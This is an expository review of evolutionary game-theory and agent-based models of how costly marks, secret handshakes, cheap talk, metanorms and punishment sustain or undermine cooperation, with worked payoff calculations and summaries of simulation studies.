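*Signals of belonging* (Macanovic, Tsvetkova and colleagues, 2024) uses an agent-based model to study where costly practices come from. In the model, they start as random acts. The population consists of two groups with opposed interests. In each round, agents meet in pairs, and one agent, the host, decides whether to trust the other, the visitor, as a villager might when a stranger approaches.

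If the host refuses, both get 20. A trusted visitor from the host's own group does best by repaying the trust, which gives both of them 40, since betrayal would give the visitor only 35. A visitor from the other group also gets 35 by betraying the host but only 30 by repaying, so he betrays, and the host is left with 5. The host can't tell which group a visitor belongs to. If α is the chance that the visitor belongs to her own group, trusting everyone pays when

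40α + 5(1 − α) > 20,

or when α is above about 43 per cent. With random meetings α is simply the group's share of the population, so hosts in a majority do best to trust everyone and hosts in a minority to trust nobody.

Visitors can also display a mark of their group, such as a tattoo or a way of speaking, at a cost c. The model's rules prevent outsiders from faking or recognising the mark, so the cost is not needed to keep the signal honest.

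When every host in the group looks for the mark, a visitor who displays it gains 20 whenever his host belongs to his own group, so he will give up as much as 20α to display it. If only some hosts look for it, he will give up proportionately less. The table applies the model's formulas to five groups.

| Group's share of the population | Whom hosts trust without marks | Most that visitors will pay for a mark | Share of visitors who must display it before hosts gain by looking |
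| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Nobody | 2 | None |
| 30% | Nobody | 6 | None |
| 40% | Nobody | 8 | None |
| 60% | Everyone | 12 | 50% |
| 80% | Everyone | 16 | 81% |

The last column shows why minorities adopt marks more easily. A minority host who starts looking for a mark that nobody displays loses nothing, because she would have turned everyone away anyway, so hosts like her can become common by chance. In a group with a 30 per cent share, displaying a mark that costs 3 becomes worthwhile once half the hosts look for it. A majority host who looks for a mark that nobody displays turns away members of her own group, does worse than her neighbours and soon copies them. The minority's advantage depends on looking being free, which it was not in Gintis and colleagues' model.

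Macanovic and colleagues simulated 500 agents for 20,000 rounds and ran each setting 20 times. Agents copied members of their own group who were more successful, and occasionally changed a trait at random. When each agent had a one in 1,000 chance of a random change per round, nearly all minority groups adopted a mark with a cost of 1. When the chance was one in 10,000, a group with a 30 per cent share adopted a mark with a cost of 3 in only five of the 20 runs. In a similar setting with a cost of 5, the group adopted the mark in one run. Majorities rarely adopted costly marks, though some with shares of 60 or 70 per cent adopted free ones.

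Cost also affected who benefited from marks. Minorities that adopted costly marks earned more than they had without them. The cost helped them mainly by keeping majorities from using marks too. When marks were free, majorities also adopted them and stopped trusting strangers. Minorities ended up worse off because their members had been exploiting that trust.

The results changed only somewhat when Macanovic and colleagues relaxed their assumptions one at a time. If outsiders could copy a mark, copying was a stable strategy only for a fairly small minority facing a fairly large majority that already used a mark. If outsiders could recognise a mark and refuse to trust anyone who displayed it, fewer minorities adopted one.

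### Enforcing the mark

In the model, the only penalty for members who fail to display the mark is losing the trust of hosts who look for it. Macanovic and colleagues leave direct punishment, such as fines or beatings, to later work. Withholding trust avoids the second-order free-riding that comes with sanctions in the public goods game. Once a group's members all display the mark, an unmarked visitor is almost certainly an outsider, so refusing him is in the host's own interest.

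The same penalty can maintain a mark that the group would be better off without. For example, in a majority with an 80 per cent share where everyone already displays a mark costing 5, hosts gain an average of 3 per meeting by refusing outsiders, which is less than the mark costs each visitor. But a visitor who dropped the mark would save 5 and lose 16, and a host who stopped looking for it would lose 3, so nobody has a reason to stop. In simulations that started with everyone using marks, the marks lasted under the conditions the formulas predicted.

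Fines could initially bring a majority to this position. If the fine for not displaying the mark exceeded its cost, visitors would display it even if no host looked for it. Once enough visitors did, hosts would gain by looking. A fine could also sustain a mark that costs more than 20α. Enforcement would therefore make marks more common, including some that cost more than they return, and someone would have to bear the cost of enforcement.

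### Cooperation that stops at the border

Researchers call cooperation of this kind parochial, because it extends only to the agent's own group. The model's payoffs make betraying outsiders profitable from the start, so it does not show that marks make groups hostile. It does suggest how distrust might outlast its cause. If peace lowered the gain from betrayal enough, visitors from the other group would repay trust, and host and visitor could earn 30 each. But if hosts still turned away anyone without the right mark, each side would get 20, and the hosts would have no chance to learn that the strangers had become trustworthy.

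Some evidence suggests that people adopt costlier marks of membership where telling friend from enemy matters more. Lang and colleagues cite a survey of 60 small-scale societies in which those that fought more wars had costlier rituals. Frequent war may lead groups to demand more of their members, or groups bound by such rituals may be readier to fight. The correlation is consistent with either explanation.

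## When free or arbitrary signals support cooperation

In the main model of *Signals of belonging*, outsiders could not copy a group's mark, but most signals are easier to fake. Free-riders also gain when others believe their promises, which gives everyone a reason to ignore cheap talk. In evolutionary models, agents learn to ignore it in some games but not in others. Even where they do, a signal can help a population for a while before defectors make it unreliable.

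### The secret handshake

In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), the economist Arthur Robson asked how cooperation might arise in a population where everyone defects. He imagined a few newcomers who send a free signal that nobody else uses, cooperate with anyone who sends it, and defect against everyone else. Robson called this a secret handshake.

Whether a free signal supports cooperation depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma from the gift example, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while their partner gets 0. Swapping the 3 and the 5 gives a stag hunt, in which two cooperators earn 5 each and a lone defector earns only 3. Each player now does best by copying the other, but a population can still settle on defection because everyone expects it.

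Suppose the population contains three strategies. Silent defectors send no signal. Handshakers send the signal and cooperate only with others who send it. Mimics send the signal and defect against everyone. If h is the share of handshakers and m the share of mimics, the average payoffs are as follows.

| Game | Silent defector | Handshaker | Mimic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 + 2h − m | 1 + 4h |
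| Stag hunt | 1 | 1 + 4h − m | 1 + 2h |

When 5 per cent of agents are handshakers and the rest are silent defectors, handshakers earn 1.10 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1.20 in the stag hunt, so they spread in both games. The outcomes differ once mimics arrive. In a prisoner's dilemma with 90 per cent handshakers and 10 per cent mimics, the mimics earn 4.6 and the handshakers 2.7. If h and m are the shares of handshakers and mimics, the mimics' lead is 2h + m. This is positive at any mix of the two, so the mimics take over and everyone earns 1 again.

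In a stag hunt with the same population, handshakers earn 4.5 and mimics earn 2.8. Mimics do better only if they are more than twice as common as handshakers, and a few mimics cannot grow to that share. Robson likewise concluded that a handshake permanently eliminates the worse equilibrium in a coordination game but brings only temporary cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

The escape requires a signal that the defectors don't already use. If they send every available signal at random, cooperating newcomers can't recognise each other. But a population can drift out of this state. *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication* (Sobel and Kim, 1995) studies a process in which agents sometimes switch to any strategy that does at least as well as the current worst performer. Defectors lose nothing by dropping a free signal that everyone ignores, so by chance they may all stop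 sending it, and a group of cooperators can then use it to recognise each other.

### Charging everyone for the handshake

If sending the handshake lowers every sender's payoff by c, mimics still do better than handshakers in the prisoner's dilemma. Handshakers earn 1 + 2h − m − c and mimics earn 1 + 4h − c, so the difference is 2h + m, the same as without the reduction.

The signal's cost, c, also makes it harder for handshakers to get started. They now spread among silent defectors only if 2h is greater than c, where h is their share of the population, so at a cost of 0.3 they need to make up more than 15 per cent. If the cost rose far enough, cooperators would stop signalling before mimics did, as with the badge in the public goods game, because among handshakers the signal raises a defector's payoff from 1 to 5 but a cooperator's only from 1 to 3.

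A signal that slightly lowers the sender's payoff can also be useful, because defectors do better by not signalling once mimics have driven out the handshakers. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) sketches the resulting cycle. Handshakers replace silent defectors, mimics replace handshakers, and silent defectors then replace mimics. The signal is unused again, so new handshakers can spread. If the signal is free, silent defectors replace mimics only by chance.

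The agents in that model also see a few of their partner's past actions, which can end the cycle. This happens if agents see at least two past actions and a cooperator loses more from being exploited than the defector gains. Agents who send the signal but judge partners by their records then replace the handshakers, because checking for the signal slightly lowers the handshakers' payoff. Later, agents stop sending the signal too, and the records sustain cooperation without it. In the example above, a defector gains 2 by exploiting a cooperator, who loses only 1, so the cycle would continue.

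*Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 1999) models a cycle in which mimics ruin the handshake that cooperators use to recognize each other, and a new group of cooperators then arrives with a different one. As mutations became extremely rare, agents cooperated about half the time on average. With more frequent mutations, simulated populations sometimes cooperated for long periods. Cooperation was generally more common when its payoff was much higher than that of mutual defection and when agents gained little by exploiting a cooperator. In some cases, though, a higher payoff for exploitation led to more cooperation.

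### More signals, and neighbours

If cooperators can always switch to a new signal for recognising each other, having more signals to choose from should help them. Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011), in *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation*, modelled a finite population whose signals initially had no meaning, and found that cooperators benefited as the number of available signals grew.

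A simplified example shows why. Suppose handshakers defect against anyone who doesn't send their signal, and each new agent arrives with a random signal. With two possible signals, a new defector has a one in two chance of carrying the handshakers' signal and being able to exploit them. With ten, the chance is one in ten, and if mimics make one signal useless, the next group of cooperators still has nine others to use.

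This assumes that handshakers would still defect against anyone who sent an unused signal. They gain nothing from that response while nobody sends the signal, so a population can gradually lose it. This loss matters in the models of costly signals below.

Meeting the same neighbours also helps cooperation survive. In *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2025) let agents make or withhold a free announcement, "I will cooperate". Each agent could then base its choice to cooperate or defect on whether its partner had made the announcement, which allows eight strategies. Defectors dominated under most conditions when any agent could meet any other, but cooperation survived much more often on a lattice, where agents met only their neighbours.

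It survived by rotation. When cooperating was cheap, the lattice went through a cycle of four strategies:

- Agents who cooperated only with announcers displaced silent defectors.
- Agents who announced and always cooperated then displaced these conditional cooperators.
- Silent agents who cooperated only with other silent agents exploited the unconditional cooperators.
- Silent defectors exploited these silent cooperators, and the cycle began again.

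Earlier work by some of the same researchers had left out the silent cooperators, and so missed this cycle.

Announcements were free, but every strategy carried a "reasoning cost" except two: announcing and always cooperating, and staying silent and always defecting. Liars therefore bore a cost that honest unconditional cooperators did not. In a harder dilemma, liars did well at a reasoning cost of 0.1 and cooperation fell. At 0.18 lying was too costly and cooperation recovered. Above 0.25 cooperation collapsed, because conditional cooperators also bore the reasoning cost and unconditional cooperators could not persist without them. So part of the success of free announcements in this model comes from a cost difference between honest and dishonest announcers.

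A little randomness also helps cooperation. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, simulated the same eight strategies and found the most cooperation when agents picked a random strategy in about one of every 1,000 updates. When agents experimented less, spells of defection lasted a long time before anyone broke them up. When they experimented much more, their random choices broke up clusters of cooperators. In a population without neighbourhoods, cooperation failed without experimentation and barely rose with it.

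### Signals with prices but no fixed meaning

Agents in that population could only send one signal or stay silent. In *Evolution of costly signaling and partial cooperation*, Salahshour (2019) found partial cooperation without neighbourhoods when agents had 20 signals. Each signal reduced its sender's payoff by a random amount between 0 and 0.1, which was the same for every sender, and the signals had no meaning at the start. The 400 agents inherited a tendency to send certain signals and a table that determined whether they cooperated, given their own signal and their partner's. They played a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earned 0.6 each, two defectors earned 0.2 each, and a lone defector earned 0.8 while its partner earned nothing.

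Agents in this model kept cooperating, though not reliably. About half the entries in their response tables stayed cooperative, and the most common encounter was between one cooperator and one defector. Salahshour explains this as a process that keeps starting again:

1. A signal becomes rare. Agents seldom meet it, so those who would cooperate with it lose very little and can become more common.
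2. Once many agents would cooperate with it, sending the signal becomes profitable, and its use grows.
3. Defectors who send it earn more than cooperators who send it, so they grow faster.
4. Agents who still cooperate with the signal now lose heavily, and their numbers fall. The signal loses its value and becomes rare again.

Salahshour calls this a "signaling war". A high cost can help a signal here by keeping it rare, which protects those who cooperate with it. This protection doesn't depend on honesty, and a free signal that had become rare for some other reason would get it too.

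*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) extended the model to 1,800 agents and 100 signals, which reduced the sender's payoff by up to 0.5. It also simplified the model by making an agent's response depend only on its partner's signal. It used the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt payoffs given above and added a snowdrift game, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn nothing, and a lone defector earns 5 while its partner earns 1.

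| Game | Random meetings | Lattice of 1,600 agents | What happened to the signals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Some cooperation, but defection more common | Substantially more cooperation | Successful signals kept changing |
| Snowdrift | Some cooperation, but defection more common | Substantially more cooperation | Successful signals kept changing |
| Stag hunt | Nearly full cooperation | Nearly full cooperation | Agents settled on a few cheap signals |

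The lattice result for the snowdrift game is a little surprising, because local interaction often reduces cooperation in that game when there are no signals. Abolhasani and colleagues suggest that neighbours develop shared responses to the signals common in their area, and that exploiters from elsewhere are less likely to trigger those responses.

In both studies, the cooperation a signal attracted mattered more than its cost. For the prisoner's dilemma, Salahshour reports that how often agents sent a signal had a rank correlation of −0.46 with its cost and 0.93 with its payoff. The high correlation with payoff is unsurprising, since the model makes profitable behaviour more common. The weak effect of cost is more informative, and is largely explained by how small the costs were. In the 2026 prisoner's dilemma, a partner's cooperation is worth 3 to a cooperator and 4 to a defector, while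 the most expensive signal costs 0.5. That signal does better than a free one if it raises the chance of the partner's cooperation by more than about 17 percentage points for a cooperator, or 12.5 for a defector. With costs of 2 or 3, the effect would presumably have been much stronger.

### Why the simplified equations fail for the prisoner's dilemma

Abolhasani and colleagues also tried to reproduce their simulations with equations that track only how common each signal is and what share of agents cooperate with it. The equations treat what an agent sends and how it responds as unrelated. Let X be the average chance that a partner cooperates. Since the partner responds to the agent's signal and not to its action, X is the same whether the agent cooperates or defects. With the payoffs above, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is then:

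- Prisoner's dilemma: 3X − (5X + 1 − X) = −(1 + X)
- Snowdrift: (3X + 1 − X) − 5X = 1 − 3X
- Stag hunt: 5X − (3X + 1 − X) = 3X − 1

In the snowdrift game, cooperation increases when X is below a third and decreases when X is above it, so the population settles on partial cooperation. In the stag hunt, cooperation takes over once X passes a third. In the prisoner's dilemma, the advantage of cooperating is negative for every X, so the equations predict that cooperation will disappear, but it survived in the simulations.

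One thing the equations leave out is that agents inherit signals and responses together. Relatives who send a new signal may also cooperate with it, like handshakers, so cooperators receive more cooperation than defectors do. If a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability a, and a defector's with probability b, cooperating pays when

3a > 1 + 4b.

For example, when b is 0.2, a must be above 0.6. The equations assume that a and b are equal, so the condition can never hold.

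They also apply the full penalty for cooperating to every signal, however rarely an agent meets it. In the simulations, an agent willing to cooperate with a signal that appears in one encounter in 200 incurs the penalty only in those encounters. Selection against that willingness is therefore weak, and the willingness can become common by chance.

Abolhasani and colleagues restored cooperation by adding a bonus for cooperating with rare signals and a smaller one for sending them. In the prisoner's dilemma the bonus for cooperating was as high as 1.4, compared with 0.2 in the snowdrift game and 0.1 in the stag hunt. A bonus of 1.4 cancels the penalty of 1 + X when X is 0.4, so partial cooperation survives, as expected. Protecting rare signals would therefore be enough to explain the simulations. But the modellers chose the size of the bonus rather than deriving it from how the agents behave,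 so it remains unclear how much each missing effect contributes.

### What talk does among people

Letting people communicate usually raises cooperation in experiments, although the prisoner's dilemma models suggest that free messages should do little for strangers who meet once. In 1995 David Sally combined the results of experiments on social dilemmas from 1958 to 1992 and found that letting people talk before a single decision raised cooperation by about 45 percentage points. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 45 effects, Daniel Balliet found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation on average. Talking face to face had a larger effect (1.21 standard deviations) than written messages (0.46).

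Talk can do more than fines. In a 2010 experiment by Marco Janssen, Elinor Ostrom and colleagues, groups of five harvested tokens from a shared screen, where the tokens grew back slowly if players took too many at once. When players could only pay to fine each other, they did, but the group's total harvest did not rise. It rose when players could exchange text messages between rounds. Players can show disapproval with a fine, but by talking they can also agree how much to take and when. Part of the benefit may therefore come from better planning, which would help even a group without free-riders.

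Whether messages support cooperation also depends on the game, much as the handshake models predict. In one laboratory prisoner's dilemma where one player could send the other a written message, players announced cooperation 80 per cent of the time but defected 90 per cent of the time. In a stag hunt, the same kind of message led to a high rate of cooperation, whereas only 19 per cent of pairs reached the better outcome without messages.

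The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that a player who intends to defect in a stag hunt like this one still prefers her partner to cooperate, because she then earns 3 instead of 1. She would therefore announce cooperation whatever she planned to do, so her partner should learn nothing from the announcement. The evolutionary models suggest why signals can still support cooperation. Mimics gain from the signal, but handshakers gain more, so in a population that learns from success, most of those who send the signal will be cooperators.

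This may also explain much of the success of talk in social dilemmas, because many people don't treat them as prisoner's dilemmas. The matchers in Weber, Weisel and Gächter's experiment would contribute if others did, so they need to know what the others will do, and a conversation gives them some idea. Suppose that exploiting a cooperative partner makes a matcher feel as bad as losing 3 would. Exploitation is then worth only 2 to her, less than the 3 she gets from mutual cooperation. She would still rather defect against a defector, so for her the game is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

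Promises can have the same effect on people who would otherwise be willing to exploit others. *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs* offers a theory of why breaking a promise carries a moderate psychological cost, and how this helps people cooperate in one-shot encounters when their interests are only partly aligned. Such promises count as cheap talk under the rules of the experiment, but players bear a psychological cost if they break them and none if they make and keep them. Talking face to face probably strengthens this effect, since it is harder to let down someone whose face and voice are familiar. But it also gives people more time to plan and more clues about each other, and Balliet's comparison cannot separate these explanations.

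Free messages can still be exploited. Song and colleagues report in *Complete strategy spaces* that laboratory studies consistently find that free messages raise cooperation at first in one-shot encounters, but that the effect fades unless the same people meet repeatedly. People who meet again can remember who broke a promise and treat them accordingly.

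## Costly punishment and the problem of who enforces

Remembering who broke a promise protects a group only if somebody acts on it, which usually leaves that person worse off. In the four-player public goods game, each of the three contributors did best by letting the other two impose the fines. Robert Axelrod simulated a larger version of this problem in 1986, and his two models became the usual starting point for work on norm enforcement.

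### The norms game

Each of Axelrod's 20 agents inherits two traits, boldness and vengefulness, which can take eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. Galan and Izquierdo set out the procedure step by step:

1. An agent gets a chance to defect. The program draws a random number S between 0 and 1, which is the chance that any given agent will see the defection. The agent knows S and defects if its boldness is higher.
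2. Defecting earns the agent 3 and takes 1 from each of the other 19.
3. Each agent that sees the defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. This takes 9 from the defector and costs the punisher 2.
4. After four rounds, in which every agent gets four chances to defect, the program creates a new generation. Agents that scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one.
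5. The program stores each trait as three binary digits, and each digit in a copy flips with a probability of 0.01.

Suppose S is 0.1, so on average 1.9 of the 19 others see a defection. If average vengefulness is 1/7, the defector's expected loss is 1.9 × 1/7 × 9, or about 2.4, which is less than the 3 it gains. At 2/7 the expected loss is about 4.9, which exceeds the gain.

Vengefulness tends to fall. If every agent has a boldness of 2/7, an agent that always punishes sees about three defections per generation and loses about 6 points by punishing them. A second-order free-rider, which never punishes, avoids this loss. Punishing also lowers a rival's score, which helps the punisher under this kind of selection, but taking 9 points from one of 19 rivals lowers the rivals' average by less than half a point.

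Once vengefulness is low, a bold mutant can defect freely and its descendants take over. When everyone defects, each agent gains 3 points per round from its own defection and loses 19 from the others'. A lone avenger can't reverse this, because it would see about half the defections and lose another 19 points per round punishing them, while each defector would lose only 4.5 on average from the punishment.

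Axelrod ran this model five times, for 100 generations each. *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, by Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, reports that two runs ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness, two with little of either, and one with a partly established norm. Axelrod concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 much longer runs, in which the norm almost always collapsed.

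### Punishing those who do not punish

Axelrod's second model adds a metanorm, which lets agents punish anyone who sees a defection and does not punish it. Each of the 18 other agents, excluding the defector, notices this lapse with the same probability S. If one of them punishes it, the punisher loses 2 and the punished agent loses 9.

When S is 0.1 and average vengefulness is a half, roughly its level at the start of the runs, an agent that ignores a defection can expect to lose 8.1, while one that punishes it loses 2. Vengeful agents also lose something by punishing non-punishers, but less than they save by avoiding punishment themselves, so vengefulness rises and boldness falls. The norm became established in all five of Axelrod's runs, and he concluded that metanorms could prevent defection if the starting conditions were favourable enough.

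The model stops the regress of enforcement by assuming that a single trait, vengefulness, governs both kinds of punishment, so no agent can punish defectors while ignoring those who fail to punish them. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this link. They also cite Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuyuki Takahashi's remark that people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting, but seldom at colleagues who don't complain about the lateness.

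### What happened when others reran the model

Galan and Izquierdo repeated the metanorms game with Axelrod's settings and then changed those settings one at a time. Each of their results below comes from 1,000 runs.

| Version of the metanorms game | Generations | What happened to the norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Axelrod's five runs | 100 | Established in all five |
| Same settings, longer runs | 1,000,000 | Collapsed in nearly 70% of runs |
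| Mutation rate of 0.001 instead of 0.01 | 200,000 | Collapsed much sooner |
| Costs and penalties of the metanorm divided by ten | 200,000 | Collapsed quickly and stayed that way |
| Temptation of 10 instead of 3 | 200,000 | Established in almost all runs |
| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs | 200,000 | Collapsed quickly in nearly all runs |

Oddly, a greater temptation to defect saves the norm, because punishers need defections to punish. When everyone is fully vengeful, defecting gains an agent 4 relative to the others, because it earns 3 and each of them loses 1. It gains a further 2S on average because each agent that punishes it loses 2, and it loses 171S in expected penalties. The gains and losses balance when S is 4/169, or about 0.024, so agents should defect only when they are very unlikely to be seen.

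Non-punishers are then very unlikely to be seen either. By my arithmetic, an agent that ignores one of these rare defections can expect to lose about 2.6, only slightly more than the 2 it would lose by punishing. If boldness falls a little further, ignoring defections becomes the better choice and vengefulness starts to fall. With a temptation of 10, agents defect at values of S up to 0.065, and the expected loss from ignoring a defection is about 7.

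The simulated agents can't have a boldness of exactly 0.024, because the traits move in steps of 1/7. Often nobody defects, so everyone scores zero and vengefulness makes no difference to success. Vengefulness can then drift down by chance until a bold mutant can defect without being punished. Some selection rules cause more random change in the population than others, so they lead to collapse sooner.

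Starting conditions affect only how long this takes. Because mutation gives every possible population some chance, however small, of turning into any other in a single generation, the share of time the model spends in each state in the long run doesn't depend on where it began. With 20 agents and 64 possible strategies for each, the model has 64²⁰ states, far too many to calculate these shares directly. *Axelrod's metanorms models* notes that without mutation, a population whose agents all had the same strategy would never change, so the starting point would have a permanent effect.

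Mahmoud and colleagues then found that the 70 per cent figure depended on how the program copied agents with tied scores. When all agents score zero, each one's score equals the average plus one standard deviation, so Axelrod's rule, read literally, gives everyone two copies. Galan and Izquierdo's program followed the rule and then deleted half the copies at random. In one such generation, this random deletion alone lowered average vengefulness from 0.71 to 0.55. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave tied agents one copy each, the norm collapsed in only 128 of 1,000 runs.

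Lowering the mutation rate did not always make collapse more likely. At a rate of 0.001, 20 of 50 runs collapsed within 400,000 generations, but at 0.0001 none did. In another set of experiments, collapse was most common at a rate of around 0.005, but the position of the peak is uncertain because there were only ten runs at each rate.

No theory of norms gave any importance to how tied scores are treated. When a choice like that changes the rate of collapse from 70 to 13 per cent, neither figure is good evidence about metanorms in general. I have more confidence in the results that follow from the payoffs and hold when such details change. Both teams found that the norm collapses without a metanorm, and both traced the metanorm's failures to periods when there was too little defection to keep agents punishing.

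The relevance of a million generations is also debatable. With Axelrod's mutation rate, the population took about 300,000 generations to converge on collapse. If a generation were a week, that would be nearly 6,000 years, and few people would call a norm that lasted that long a failure. Galan and Izquierdo reply that nothing in the model fixes the length of a generation. For programs that adapted every second, 300,000 generations would take about three and a half days, which could matter for systems like those in *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems*, by Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues.

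### Punishment can stabilise harmful norms too

Axelrod's agents enforce a norm that benefits the group, but punishment can also enforce norms that don't. Suppose the four players in the public goods game follow a rule that everyone must burn 10 of their 20 tokens. If one player refuses, each of the other three spends 2 tokens to fine that player 6. Refusing saves 10 tokens but loses 18 in fines, so nobody gains by breaking the rule, even though it makes everyone 10 tokens poorer.

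Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed this more generally. They considered strategies that punish anyone who breaks a rule and anyone who fails to punish. Once such a strategy is common, it can keep almost any behaviour stable. The total fine has to exceed what an agent saves by breaking the rule, but, as with the condition for an honest signal, the benefit to the group is irrelevant. Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, modelled genetic and cultural evolution together and also found stable norms that lower the payoffs of both individuals and groups.

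The rule is much harder to start than to maintain. A lone enforcer among three players who ignore the rule would burn 10 tokens and spend another 6 on fines. The others still wouldn't comply, because a fine of 6 is too small to make anyone burn 10.

Punishing can benefit the punisher overall if they gain more from an offender's better behaviour than they give up to impose the fine. Even then, Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain, punishers can become only a modest share of the population, because other contributors free-ride on them. A theory of enforcement therefore has to explain how punishers become common and why so many of the norms they enforce are useful.

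### Competition between groups

*The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) proposed that groups with more cooperators tend to replace groups with fewer. Many biologists doubted that such competition could sustain costly cooperation in large groups, because selection inside each group favours free-riders. Punishment makes it easier for group competition to sustain cooperation, because punishers' disadvantage shrinks as free-riders become rarer.

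In their model, contributing lowers a member's payoff by 0.2, and each member's share of the public good rises to 0.5 if everyone contributes. Without punishment, a free-rider always does 0.2 better than a contributor. Punishing lowers a punisher's payoff by 0.2 times the share of the group that free-rides. In a group of punishers where members free-ride only by mistake, 2 per cent of the time, a contributor who never punishes does only 0.004 better than a punisher. This advantage is 50 times smaller than the free-rider's, so fairly weak competition between groups can overcome it.

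Competition between groups is mild. Each group has a 1.5 per cent chance per year of entering a contest with another, and the more cooperative group is more likely to win. *Model 11*, a tutorial that rebuilds the simulation, notes that the losers need not die. They may disband and join the winners, and a society can also grow by attracting migrants.

Competition between groups would also help explain why useful norms are common, since a group that burned half its tokens would tend to lose to one that didn't. It explains less about how punishment begins, because the simulation starts with one group of punishers only and 127 groups of free-riders. A lone punisher in a group of free-riders would earn about 0.4 less than its neighbours, unless it could first find out whether others were willing to join in.

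### Freedom to opt out

Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, found a way for punishers to spread without an already existing group of them. In their model, five members of a population of 100 repeatedly get the chance to join a public goods game. Anyone who declines receives a safe payoff of 1. Contributing costs 1 and the pool triples, so players earn 2 each if all contribute and nothing if all free-ride. Each punisher also fines every free-rider 1 and pays 0.3 per fine.

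If most players free-ride, opting out earns more and becomes common. The few who still take part then play in small groups, where the dilemma disappears. In a group of two, a player gets back 1.5 for each unit contributed, so even a selfish player gains by contributing. Contributors become more common and groups fill up. In a full group of five, the return is only 0.6, so free-riding earns more again.

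When nearly everyone has opted out, punishers have nobody to fine, so they do as well as contributors who don't punish and are just as likely to take over. Free-riders soon replace the non-punishing contributors but can't replace punishers. Non-punishing contributors can still displace punishers by chance, though this usually takes a long time. The table shows how often each type made up nearly the whole population when mutations were very rare.

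| Rules of the game | Opted out | Free-riders | Contributors who do not punish | Punishers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone must take part | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Players may opt out, and nobody can punish | 48% | 13% | 39% | – |
| Players may opt out, and punishers fine free-riders | 9% | 5% | 14% | 72% |
| Players may opt out, but punishers fine them as well | 28% | 8% | 24% | 40% |

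Fining people for staying away makes punishers less common, because punishers become established when people are free to stay away. Hauert and colleagues also tried a metanorm, under which people who fail to punish are themselves punished, and it barely changed the results. Mutations in the model are so rare that punishers, non-punishers and free-riders are seldom present together, so punishers have little opportunity to catch anyone failing to punish.

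The argument applies only to cooperation that meets three conditions. People who opt out must lose access to the benefit, which is possible for a hunting party but not for a stable climate. Opting out must be better than taking part when everyone free-rides. And two people must be able to produce as much per head as a large group, which they can't do when building an irrigation canal.

A more serious objection is that Hauert and colleagues let only contributors punish. In *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games*, Rand and Nowak (2011) let every type punish every other. Punishment then no longer increased cooperation, and selection often favoured strategies that punished contributors. They describe punishment as mostly a way to protect oneself against competitors. Their result depends partly on letting those who opt out of the game punish contributors. If only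 free-riders can punish contributors, selection can still favour cooperation, and in at least one experiment with people, those who punished contributors were mainly free-riders.

Shin, Vallury and colleagues (2022), in *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection*, extended Boyd and colleagues' simulation by letting agents opt out. In groups of 20 to 60, this option tended to reduce cooperation whatever the payoff for staying out. In groups of 80 to 120, it increased cooperation only when that payoff was between about 0.8 and 1.0. At a payoff of 1.05, cooperation dropped sharply because too many agents opted out.

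When everyone free-rides in this model, each member earns 1, which is more than opting out yields in nearly all of the helpful range. The cycle in Hauert and colleagues' model therefore can't explain the benefit. A likelier explanation is that opting out gives free-riders a better alternative once punishers make free-riding unprofitable. For instance, in a group where half the members punish and the rest free-ride, a free-rider earns 0.85 but would earn 0.95 by opting out. Each departure leaves the punishers with one fewer person to fine.

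### Making enforcement cheaper among neighbours

In *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025) tested whether punishers can achieve more by choosing where to punish harshly. Each agent lives on a lattice and belongs to five overlapping groups of five. Some punishers always impose a basic fine. Others decide whether to double both the fine and their own cost based on how many group members contribute.

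In one version of the model, these conditional punishers double the fine, and their own cost, when at least half the group contributes. In the other, they do so when fewer than half contribute. With a basic cost of 0.4 per fine, a punisher alone among four free-riders pays 1.6 in that group under the first rule and 3.2 under the second. The second rule therefore costs punishers most where they are outnumbered and least likely to convert anyone. Under the first rule, they spend most along the borders of cooperative areas, where each new contributor can raise the share of contributors in a neighbouring group above half.

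The first rule needed a basic fine of about 0.46 to break the dominance of free-riders, compared with 0.54 for the second. This 15 per cent difference is between two conditional rules, although Lee and colleagues present it as a saving over uniform punishment. A lower basic fine also does not necessarily mean that punishers spend less in total, because the first rule doubles the fine wherever contributors are in the majority.

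The difference also depends on the starting arrangement and the parameters. When the simulation started with blocks of each strategy instead of a random mixture, the second rule needed a fine of only about 0.51. When the public good was more productive but each fine cost 0.9, punishers almost disappeared under both rules, and contributors and free-riders each held about half the lattice. All the punishers in this model are contributors, so it does not test whether careful targeting would still work if free-riders could retaliate with fines.

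## Signalling a willingness to punish

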